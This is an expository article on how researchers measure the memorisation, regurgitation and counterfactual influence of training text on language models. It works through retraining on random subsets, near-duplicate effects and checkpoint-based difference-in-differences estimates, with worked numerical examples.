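# Measuring How Memorised Training Text Influences What Language Models Write

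## Stored, reproduced or influential: what is being measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters so that it predicts, as well as it can, the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Most of what the parameters encode is general, such as grammar, facts that many pages repeat, or the usual structure of a news report. But they can also encode a particular passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it. A passage can also change what the model writes without any of the passage's words appearing in the output.

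People measure these effects partly because training data contain phone numbers and other private details. Publishers have also sued over copied articles, as the *New York Times* did against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and developers who report test scores need to know whether the test questions were in the training data. These purposes require different measurements, because a model may store an article without ever printing it, and may print a text that it would still have produced if any one document had been left out of its training data.

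### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, use the example of "once upon a". A model whose training data include fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability. A separate procedure then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the text can vary between runs.

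The same probabilities also serve to score text that already exists. Take the sentence "Once upon a time it rained." and suppose that a model, given "Once", assigns these (invented) probabilities to the tokens that follow:

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| upon | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| a | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| time | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| it | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| rained | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| . | 0.25 | 1.39 |

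The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token that the model predicts with certainty has a loss of 0. The six losses add up to 10.47 nats, or 1.74 nats per token. Researchers usually report this per-token average as the loss of a text. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole continuation, about 1 in 35,000.

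Nearly all of the loss comes from the last three tokens. Any model trained on English gives "upon a time" a high probability, so a low loss on those words is not evidence that this particular sentence was in the training data. A probability of 0.9 for "rained" would be much stronger evidence.

Small differences in loss per token add up over a passage. A drop of 0.1 nats makes a single token about 10% more probable, which would raise the probability of "rained" only from 0.010 to 0.011. A drop of 0.1 nats per token over 50 tokens makes the whole passage about 150 times more probable.

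### Upstream text and downstream output

Developers train a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied corpus. Many developers then add midtraining, which Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) define in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised material, such as code or mathematics, with general pretraining data. They treat continued pretraining as the limiting case, with no general data in the mixture. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that midtraining keeps the next-token objective. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, introduces other objectives. It usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement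 learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Olmo 3 family of open models was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle.

Upstream text is training text whose later effect someone wants to measure. It may be a sentence, a document or an entire dataset, and it can come from any stage of training. A fine-tuning conversation is upstream of the finished assistant's answers, just as a web page from pretraining is. Text in the user's prompt is not upstream, because it affects the output through the model's input rather than its parameters. Downstream output is what the model later predicts or writes, possibly after more training. This includes the probabilities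 it assigns to text written by others, as well as its own answers.

In their midtraining experiments, Liu, Neubig and Xiong measured how a whole dataset affected models' later predictions. They gave one group of billion-parameter models a midtraining mixture with 20% code, gave a control group the same amount of general web text, and then fine-tuned both on Python. Loss on held-out Python was 1.888 for the first group and 2.174 for the control, so the models given the code mixture typically assigned the correct token about a third more probability. Midtraining on mathematics did not change the Python loss. The comparison establishes the dataset's effect without identifying any copied lines.

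### Three claims

Whether a model retains a text depends on its parameters. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as a model giving a specific training sequence an unusually high probability compared with similar text from outside the training data. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on books by measuring the probability it gave to the next 50 tokens of a passage. To count as memorised, a passage had to exceed a probability threshold that ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book.

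Even a probability as small as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage is a loss of only 1.24 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.29 for each correct token. Predicting 50 tokens in a row that well can be too good for prose that was never in the training data. A passage can therefore be stored even though nobody will ever see the model produce it. At a billion attempts a second, a passage just above the lowest threshold would take about 30 billion years to appear, on average.

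Stored text can also stay hidden for other reasons. A chatbot's operator can filter the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this, imperfectly by their own account, with Google Books, which holds scans of complete books but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews. It is also possible that nobody has found the right prompt. In late 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually produced other text, some of it from its training data, and the team recovered more than ten thousand training examples for $200. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue persuasively that the model had memorised these texts all along. Failing to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from a model.

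A model reproduces training text when it writes that text exactly or nearly, whether or not any particular document was responsible. GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions that its coding assistant Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees, and counted 41 that recited specific training code. All 41 occurred in at least ten training files, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot started an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a standard software licence that had appeared more than 700,000 times in training. Copilot would almost certainly still have offered the licence if GitHub had deleted any one of those copies and retrained it.

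Deleting every exact copy of a text may not stop a model from reproducing it either. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, took 1,000 sequences of 50 tokens that a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed word for word when prompted with the first half. Licence headers and other boilerplate were common among the sequences they found. They removed all verbatim occurrences from the training data and trained a new model, which still completed 74.4% of the sequences.

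Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, had earlier found that up to 40% of sequences survived in a similar experiment. To find the cause, they traced only a few of the surviving sequences, chosen at random, but each had near-duplicates in the corpus. When they instead deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, about 1% of the targets survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The licence text therefore does come from the training data, but from many near-identical documents, so seeing no change after removing one shows that the documents are redundant.

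A text influences a model if the model would predict or write something different without that text in its training data. This can happen without copying, as the Python experiment shows. An influence can also change the model's probabilities without changing its output. If a change in the training data lowered the probability of "time" after "once upon a" from 0.97 to 0.90, greedy decoding would still print "time".

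### Memorisation, regurgitation, extraction, reconstruction

Courts and researchers do not always use the terms for storage and reproduction in the same way. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, say a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Reconstruction means recovering the copy by any means, including techniques not yet invented. Regurgitation is the narrower case in which the model generates the near-exact copy as output, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that the user deliberately caused.

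They call memorisation a back-end phenomenon, because it happens in training and belongs to the model, and regurgitation and extraction front-end phenomena, because they happen when someone runs the model. The distinction matters in the *Times* case, where OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that the newspaper had probably manipulated its prompts. If so, the copying would count as extraction, but that would not affect whether the articles are in the model.

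These terms do not cover influence. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. They do not count these pictures as memorisation because no such picture was in the training data, even though the output depends on training images of Darth Vader.

Technical papers use some of the same words differently. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) counts a string as extractable if greedy decoding produces it from the words that precede it in the training data, regardless of the user's intention. For example, the prompt "My phone number is" might produce the number that followed those words in training. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses "reconstruction" to mean filling in a learned template, such as a chapter index. This is close to the opposite of memory, since the model can fill in the template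 correctly even if that exact sequence never appeared in training.

This second usage points to a limit on Cooper and Grimmelmann's principle that regurgitation implies memorisation. The inference holds only where the model could not have produced the text another way. They acknowledge this when they discuss "repeat after me" prompts, since ChatGPT repeated a *Star Trek* monologue and a newly invented parody of it equally well. In their deletion study, Liu and colleagues use the more neutral word "completion" when a model produces the expected continuation, and keep "extraction" for completions that they can also show to be in the training data.

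### The counterfactual question

A claim about a text's influence on a model is a claim about what the model would have written if its training data had lacked that text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared how well a model predicts a document with and without that document in its training data. The difference, called counterfactual memorization or self-influence, was generally low for templated pages with many near-duplicates, because the model can learn the same content from the remaining copies. It was higher for reports of specific events. They also measured how the presence of one text in training changes the model's prediction of another, which is counterfactual influence in the general sense.

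The direct way to measure a text's influence is to retrain the model without it, but hardly anyone can afford to do this for a large model. Ettinger and colleagues put the time from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. One rerun would also not be enough. Training involves random choices, so two models trained on identical data differ a little, and the effect of a single document can easily be smaller than that difference. Zhang and colleagues averaged across 400 models for each dataset they studied, which would cost $1.1 billion at the Olmo 3 price but was feasible with their models of about 112 million parameters.

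The question also has to be made more precise before anyone can answer it. Removing "this text" might mean removing one copy or every near-duplicate, and the licence case shows how much the answer can differ between the two. If the new model is to train on the same amount of data, other text must replace what was removed. Sampled answers vary from one attempt to the next, so comparing two of them reveals little, and researchers mostly compare probabilities instead. Outsiders often cannot begin at all, because many developers release a model's parameters without its training data.

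Researchers therefore use several methods. Some train many small models with and without a text, and then have to argue that the result applies to larger ones. Others plant texts in a single training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten experiments into one run of 210 billion tokens by altering 1.8% of the data. Gradient methods start from a finished model and use the direction in which a text pushes the parameters to estimate the effect of removing that text from training. Probes compare a model's probabilities, outputs or internal activations on training text with those on matched text from outside the training data, which measures storage and reproduction more directly than influence. Searching the training corpus for an output's possible sources can find a match, but doesn't show that the match affected the output. Following an effect from one training stage to the next requires a saved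 copy of the model from each stage. Olmo 3 comes with these copies. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model that also does, with a checkpoint for every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

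## Comparing models trained with and without a text

The measure that Zhang and colleagues used for documents comes from work on classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" to an input such as a photograph. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, wanted to explain why the most accurate classifiers also fit examples with wrong or eccentric labels. For a training example i in a dataset S, his measure is:

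mem(i) = P(a model trained on S gives i its recorded label) − P(a model trained on S without i gives i its recorded label)

The probabilities reflect the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Feldman regards a label as memorised if the difference exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair", but a model trained without it is unlikely to, so the difference is large. For an ordinary photograph of a cat labelled "cat", the difference is close to 0, because the model can learn that label from other photographs of cats.

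In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) applied the same subtraction to pairs of examples. They defined the influence of a training example i on an example z as how much including i in the training data changes the probability that the model labels z correctly. Self-influence is the influence of an example on itself.

### From labels to passages

A passage of text has no single label, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the probability of a correct label with a score M for how well a model predicts a text. Let A(S) be the model that results from training on a random subset S of the corpus. The counterfactual influence of a training text x on a text x′ is then:

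infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′), given x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x′), given x ∉ S]

mem(x) = infl(x ⇒ x)

E is the average over subsets and the randomness of training. The text x′ can be a held-out article, another training text or something a model wrote.

Their score M is per-token accuracy. At each position the model receives the true preceding tokens, and M is the fraction of positions at which its most probable token is the right one. An influence of 0.10 therefore means ten more correct tokens in every hundred. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, use the loss L instead. Because a lower loss means a better prediction, they reverse the subtraction, so that a positive value still means that x helped:

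I(x ⇒ x′) = E[L(x′), given x ∉ S] − E[L(x′), given x ∈ S]

Loss and accuracy can disagree. If the probability of a correct token rises from 0.01 to 0.30, its loss falls by 3.4 nats, but accuracy stays the same if another token has a probability of 0.40. A rise from 0.45 to 0.47 lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats but can make the correct token the most probable one. Loss is more sensitive, while accuracy is closer to what greedy decoding would produce. For both scores, the model receives the true preceding tokens, so a good result does not show that it could write the passage unaided.

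### Training on random subsets

Feldman's definition, taken literally, requires a new set of models for every example. Feldman and Zhang calculate that measuring all 50,000 examples of a typical image dataset to within 0.1 would take millions of training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a small experiment that applied the literal method to GPT2-small and 1,024 sequences from Wikipedia, 50 of which were candidates for removal. Each repetition required one model trained on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out a different candidate, so 50 repetitions took 2,550 runs. Removing each of the 1,024 sequences in turn would have taken 51,250.

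Feldman and Zhang avoid this cost by leaving out many examples at once, at random. Adapted to text, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the corpus and train a model on it. Repeat this with a new subset for each of several hundred models.
2. Record which texts each model's subset contained.
3. Score every model on x′.
4. For a given x, split the models into those trained with x and those trained without it.
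5. Subtract the mean score of the models without x from the mean score of the models with x, or the other way round if the score is loss.

Only the first step takes much compute, and the same models can be reused for every x. The precision depends on the number of models, not the number of texts. Feldman and Zhang prove an upper bound on the error. For 4,000 models, each trained on a random 70% of the data, the bound is about 0.035 on a scale from −1 to 1.

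They also checked the estimates by removing images and retraining. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, they found 888 test images on which at least one training image had a large estimated influence. When they retrained without those training images, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, averaged over 100 runs. This accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point fall in accuracy on the whole test set. Retraining only the last layer of the network was 720 times faster than the full procedure, but it identified only 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099.

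### A worked example

Suppose that someone trains eight models, four with a text x and four without it, and measures their losses on a passage x′ of 50 tokens. The numbers are invented:

| Models | Loss on x′, in nats per token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with x | 2.1, 2.3, 2.2, 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Trained without x | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 | 2.5 |

The influence of x on x′ is 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3 nats per token. The losses within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.08²/4 + 0.08²/4), or about 0.06. The influence is about five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the experimenter chose this pair of texts in advance. Chance could explain it if the experimenter picked the pair because it had the largest influence among a million pairs.

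Over 50 tokens, an influence of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 15 nats, which makes the passage about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times more probable. That factor is much less certain than the influence, because the error is also multiplied by 50. A 95% confidence interval for the influence is about 0.16 to 0.44 nats per token, so the factor could be from about three thousand to four billion.

Even so, the model will not write the passage. The passage's probability has risen from about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, still far below 10⁻²⁷, the lowest threshold at which Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as memorised. The correct tokens typically have a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.08, so greedy decoding would very probably depart from the passage within a few words. Training on x clearly changed the model's predictions, but the passage would not appear in either group's outputs.

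### Influence between news articles

Zhang and colleagues used the procedure on the news collection RealNews, the web corpus C4 and the English Wikipedia. They took about 2.1 million documents from each and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. For a typical document, about 100 models were therefore trained with it and about 300 without it.

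To see whether 400 models were enough, the researchers divided them into separate sets and used each set to rank the documents by self-influence. The rankings varied a good deal with six models per set, but by 96 models the correlation between them was levelling off near 1. Rankings from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, although this slightly overstates the agreement because the 192 are among the 400.

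Even when self-influence rankings are stable, influence estimates for pairs of texts may be less so, because there are far more pairs and most of their values are tiny. In Feldman and Zhang's image experiments, two independent sets of 2,000 models each yielded nearly 1,100 high-influence pairs, and about 82% of the pairs found with each set were also found with the other.

For RealNews, Zhang and colleagues show what different amounts of influence look like in pairs of articles:

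| Influence on accuracy | Training article | Held-out article |
|---|---|---|
| 0.378 | Reuters report on archaeologists in an Israeli cave | The same text, at an address starting with "http" instead of "https" |
| 0.121 | Report on a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI | An almost identical report on another website |
| 0.067 | Report on a preseason ice hockey game in Anaheim | A slightly reworded report on another website |
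| 0.036 | Report on a recall of Butterball turkey | Another outlet's report on the recall, with some of the same official wording |

Paired articles with an influence below 0.02 had no visible relation to each other. An influence of 0.01 in this experiment is therefore not evidence that one article affected the prediction of another. Values slightly above 0.02 are ambiguous. Some came from articles that shared little more than an opening formula. Others came from templated pages that closely resembled each other, but the influence was spread across many similar pages in the training data.

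Most held-out articles received almost no influence from any single training article. The training articles that did strongly influence a held-out article nearly always had high self-influence too, but high self-influence did not guarantee a strong influence on held-out articles. Once an article's self-influence exceeded 0.4, its largest influence on any held-out article dropped markedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many such texts are of low quality, so a model has to memorise them to predict them but learns nothing that applies elsewhere. For example, a report printed entirely in capital letters had a self-influence of 0.65, one of the highest scores.

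A single article probably has a smaller effect on a large model than on these 400 models, because developers usually make far fewer passes over a pretraining corpus. Each of the 400 went through its data 60 times, although accuracy on held-out text started to fall after about five passes. Self-influence grew with the number of passes. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on sensitive records, where memorisation of the private details kept rising until about ten times the number of passes that gave the best validation loss.

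### Influence on generated text

Zhang and colleagues also measured influence on model-written text. They took 24,576 published passages generated by Grover-Mega, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on RealNews, and measured how much each RealNews article helped their own small models predict those passages. The largest influences were about half the size of the largest on held-out articles, and high values were rarer.

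They offer two explanations. First, their sample was small compared with those in earlier studies of copying, which generated more than 100,000 passages, so it may not have included passages on the subjects of many memorised articles. Second, Grover was trained on all of RealNews, but they measured only the first two million or so articles, so the article that most influenced a passage could be one they left out. Both explanations are plausible, and either would mean that the experiment underestimated the influence of training articles on Grover's writing.

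Another limitation, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the scores come from the 112-million-parameter models and not from Grover. A high score is good evidence that a training article and a generated passage share specific content, but it does not establish that Grover would have written something else without the article. Testing that would require retraining Grover without it.

### Why near-duplicates lower self-influence

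About 38,000 of the RealNews articles had at least one near-duplicate in the training data. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower self-influence (a correlation of −0.39). But models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times, so an article that a model can reproduce may have a self-influence close to zero.

Meeus and colleagues measured both quantities on the same records. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on a public collection of questions and answers. Of their 1,500 records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 formed 100 groups of five, and the records within a group shared the same question. One record in each group had the original answer, and the other four each had that answer with one token replaced by a random one. They trained 1,000 models, including each record in each model's data with a probability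 of one half, and calculated the influence of every record on every other.

They then asked a model fine-tuned on all 1,500 records the same questions and compared its answers with the training answers. For this they used BLEU, which scores the overlap between the word sequences of two texts from 0 to 1. The averages were:

| Measure | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
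| Self-influence, in nats | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of output to training answer (BLEU) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Top-1 Influence Margin | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates seem about a third as memorised as the unique ones when measured by self-influence, but the model's answers resembled them five times as closely. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model gave the wrong inventor and date, then reproduced the last two sentences of the training answer word for word.

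The unique records are a real case of the 0.3-nat example, with a much larger effect. A self-influence of 1.41 nats makes each correct token about four times as probable, yet the model's answers shared almost no wording with the training answers.

A simplified case shows why near-duplicates lower self-influence. Suppose a corpus contains five interchangeable versions of a passage. A model's loss on the passage is 2.0 nats if it trained on at least one version and 3.5 if it trained on none, so the shared content lowers the loss by 1.5 nats. Removing one version from the full corpus has no effect, because four remain. If each model trains on a random half of the corpus, a model trained without version x also lacks the other four in only 1 case out of 16. The measured self-influence of x is then 1.5/16, or about 0.09 nats. If each model trains on a random quarter, the other four are all missing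 about 32% of the time, and the measured self-influence is about 0.47 nats.

The result therefore depends on both the text and the subset size the experimenter chooses. Adding up the influences of all five versions gives about 0.47 nats with halves and 2.4 with quarters, but the true figure is 1.5. The near-duplicates of Meeus and colleagues were not perfectly interchangeable, which is presumably why self-influence fell by two thirds rather than almost to zero.

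Meeus and colleagues propose the Top-1 Influence Margin as a way to notice the problem. It is the largest influence that any training text has on x′, divided by the second largest:

IM(x′) = largest influence on x′ / second-largest influence on x′

For a unique record, the largest influence is normally the record's influence on itself, which was on average nine times the next largest. If this ratio, called the margin, is close to 1, another record contributed nearly as much. The measure was also tested on CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs, where nobody had planted duplicates. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, while a second image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two images were visibly near-duplicates.

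The margin works well as a warning, but it does not measure the effect of the shared content, because it would be close to 1 whether a text had one near-duplicate or fifty. With very many copies, each copy's influence could also be too small to distinguish from noise, and the ratio of two such values means little.

### Removing whole groups of texts

The obvious reply is to remove all the related texts together. For a group G, the influence in terms of loss becomes:

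I(G ⇒ x′) = E[L(x′), with no member of G in training] − E[L(x′), with all of G in training]

For the five interchangeable versions, this gives the correct 1.5 nats. It does not necessarily require more models, because the experimenter can randomly include or exclude whole clusters of near-duplicates instead of single documents and otherwise follow the same five steps. But this works only for groups identified before training.

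Whether to remove one text or a group also depends on the purpose. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining", which undoes the effect of particular examples, from "unlearning", which undoes the effect of everything in the training data that represents the same behaviour or concept. Someone who withdraws consent for their own records is asking for untraining. A developer who wants a model without knowledge of a dangerous procedure needs unlearning, because deleting three descriptions of it achieves little if thirty others remain. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that listing every member of such a group may be impossible in practice, and that a few examples do not determine what else belongs to it.

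Liu and colleagues found that models could still complete far more sequences when only exact copies were removed from the training data than when every short overlap was removed, so the result of a deletion experiment depends heavily on what counts as a copy. For their deletion experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk selected sequences that the original model completed at one checkpoint. The retrained model failed to complete about a quarter of them. Removal does not explain all of these failures, because the original model, which was trained on every copy, also completed fewer of the sequences at other checkpoints.

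The group of texts removed can be small if it is well chosen. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines email addresses that a model began to reproduce after further fine-tuning, although the new data contained no exact duplicates of them. The experimenters searched the latest batch of data for text that matched the names in the addresses, removed it, and repeated only that stage of training. Afterwards, 10 of the 177 addresses were still memorised. Repeating one stage also takes far less computation than training from the beginning, but it cannot undo what the model learned earlier.

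However, matching word sequences will not always find the group. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of a short text that was almost certainly absent from the models' earlier training data. Even when random tokens replaced about half of each copy, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. They designed these copies to evade detection, but ordinary corpora contain milder cases. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that natural corpora contain many "fuzzy duplicates", very unevenly distributed, so a study that counts only exact copies may attribute to them memorisation that partly comes from their near-duplicates.

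Removing too much text creates a different problem, because a model may get worse simply from having less data. Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorised 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. Without the second experiment, one might have attributed the whole drop to the loss of memorised images. A study that removes groups of texts needs a similar control, or replacement text of the same kind and length.

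### Experiments with fewer models

Several hundred training runs are infeasible for models of a realistic size, so some researchers compare just one model trained with the texts and one trained without them. *Hubble* (2025) describes four such pairs, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and training set size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). In each pair, one model trained on a standard corpus and the other on the same corpus with planted texts. Comparing the two models shows the combined effect of all the planted texts. To check whether different kinds of planted text interfered with one another, the developers trained three more models, each with only one kind (copyright, privacy or test questions).

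Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split a fine-tuning dataset into two random halves and train one model on each. For a text x in the first half, with T tokens of interest, their score is the average difference in log-probability:

TRA(x) = (1/T) Σ [log p₁(token) − log p₂(token)]

Here p₁ comes from the model trained on the half with x, and p₂ from the model trained on the other half. This is the same comparison as the loss-based self-influence, but with two models instead of a thousand. Its average over all training texts equals, in expectation, the difference between test loss and training loss. For a single text the estimate is noisy, because the two runs also differ in their random choices and in all their other training data. If near-duplicates fall into different halves, both models train on the content they share, so the method underestimates the influence of that content unless related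 records are kept in the same half.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests estimating the loss without x from the test loss on unseen strings of similar frequency, which removes the need for a second model. This is reasonable for the artificial languages in its experiments, where one can generate as many comparable strings as needed. Finding unseen text that is as predictable as a news report about a specific event is much harder.

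Even a perfect set of retrained models shows only a text's average effect across training runs. *Position* (2026) points out that data from late in training influence a model more, so the result depends on whether researchers reshuffle the data and retrain or measure the text's effect on one particular finished model. A text that appeared in the last thousand steps of a run may have affected that model more than the average over reshuffled runs would suggest. To measure that effect, researchers have to hold the rest of the run fixed, either by following the model through training or by approximating the effect from gradients.

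## Following a text's effect through training

If developers save checkpoints during a run, researchers can measure how well the model predicted a passage just before training on it, just afterwards, and at every later checkpoint. The loss on the passage usually falls, but a model in training gets better at predicting almost all text, so the fall alone does not show that training on the passage had any effect.

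### Difference-in-differences

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, remove the general improvement with a method from econometrics. They subtract the change on held-out text from the change over the same period on a batch, the group of sequences a model processes before each parameter update.

Let Y(c, B) be the average log-probability that the checkpoint at step c gives to the texts in batch B, and let Y(c, H) be the same average for held-out texts H. Log-probability is loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. If the model trained on B at step g, the effect at step c is:

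effect(g, c) = Y(c, B) − Y°(c, B)

Y° is what the same run would have given if it had skipped B. Nobody can observe this value, but two assumptions make it possible to estimate it:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on B, the model's predictions of B would have improved as much, on average, as its predictions of H did: Y°(c, B) − Y°(g−1, B) = Y(c, H) − Y(g−1, H).
- **No anticipation.** Training on B has no effect before it happens: Y°(g−1, B) = Y(g−1, B).

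Together they give Y°(c, B) = Y(g−1, B) + Y(c, H) − Y(g−1, H). Subtracting this from Y(c, B) gives the estimator:

effect(g, c) = [Y(c, B) − Y(g−1, B)] − [Y(c, H) − Y(g−1, H)]

Here is an example with invented losses, in nats per token:

| | Just before training on B | Just after | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on batch B | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Loss on held-out text | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Estimated effect | | 0.2 | 0.1 |

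Just after the model trains on the batch, its loss has fallen by 0.4 nats on the batch and 0.2 on the held-out text. The effect is therefore 0.2 nats, which makes each correct token about 22% more probable. Comparing only the two losses after training would give 0.3, because the loss on the batch was already 0.1 nats lower beforehand. By the last checkpoint, the total falls are 0.5 and 0.4 nats, so the effect has halved to 0.1, even though the loss on the batch never rose.

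The no-anticipation assumption is safe, since a model cannot learn from a batch it has not reached. Parallel trends could fail if near-duplicates of B turned up later in training, because their effect would be counted as part of the effect of step g. Parallel trends is still a weaker assumption than the one behind the simple comparison, which requires the batch and the held-out text to be equally difficult from the start. The estimate is also usually less noisy, because hard texts tend to stay hard, so subtracting the earlier scores removes much of the variation between texts.

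The estimator works for batches but not for single texts. A single article may become easier to predict because the model has since read about the same subject, and the average trend on held-out text cannot correct for that. The batch average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed, so an effect of 0.01 nats could mean that every text gained 0.01 nats or that one text in a hundred gained a full nat. The estimator's advantage is that it describes one particular model, whereas the many-model estimates average over training runs.

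### What the Pythia checkpoints show

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Pythia has a regular checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, so they pooled the batches between checkpoints, sampled 100 sequences from each pool, and compared them with 2,000 held-out sequences. Their "instantaneous" effects are therefore measured up to 1,000 steps after the model trained on a sequence. They focused on the first pass through the data, which ended at about step 95,000.

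Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. In the 70-million-parameter model, a text's effect was no longer detectable at later checkpoints, while in larger models the average effect declined and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. By the end of the first pass through the training data, the most recent batches had the largest effect, and many batches no longer had a statistically significant one.

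The immediate effect was stronger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes the model learn more from each batch but also overwrite more of what it learned before. Near the end of training the updates are small, so a batch has a weaker immediate effect but more of it lasts. This explanation is plausible, but these runs cannot separate it from recency, because the batches used at the lowest learning rate were also followed by the least training.

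The pattern over time was similar across model sizes, and the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well, so small pilot runs are useful. However, per-token accuracy missed most of the immediate effects that log-probability detected in the 410-million-parameter model.

### One passage at step 200

Researchers can follow a single text's effect by training the same model twice with one change and comparing the runs as they diverge. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters. Each run had 9,536 steps, and each step used 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At step 200, when the learning rate peaked, they replaced one row.

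Each run had four versions. In the first, the new row contained a 194-token passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist for the Beatles. In the second, it contained a similar passage about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr in 1964. The third had random keyboard characters, and the fourth kept the original row. Speck and Shepard repeated all four with eight random seeds. A seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, and runs with the same seed had identical parameters, bit for bit, until step 199. Any later difference must come from the replaced row.

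The rest of the new row was the same in all three altered versions but absent from the unaltered run. To isolate a passage, Speck and Shepard therefore compared the models that had trained on it with those that had trained on the other prose passage. The table gives the advantage of the first group over the second, in nats per token:

| Passage | 50 steps later | Final step | Minimum detectable effect at the final step |
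|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.0389 | 0.0095 | 0.0249 |
| Real drummer | 0.0437 | −0.0093 | 0.0792 |

After 50 steps, the advantage was positive for both passages in all eight seeds. For the pianist passage it totalled 7.5 nats, which made the passage about 1,900 times more probable but still far too improbable for the model to write. At the final step, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.25 and 0.71).

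The minimum detectable effect is the effect size that the experiment would have detected 80% of the time. The early effect for the pianist was 1.6 times this value, so it would probably have shown up at the end if it had persisted in full. The early effect for the drummer was little more than half this value. The published figures imply 95% confidence intervals at the final step of about −0.01 to 0.03 nats for the pianist, which excludes the early effect, and −0.07 to 0.05 nats for the drummer, which includes it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model learned both passages, but it is good evidence that the model later lost much of what it had learned only for the passage about the pianist.

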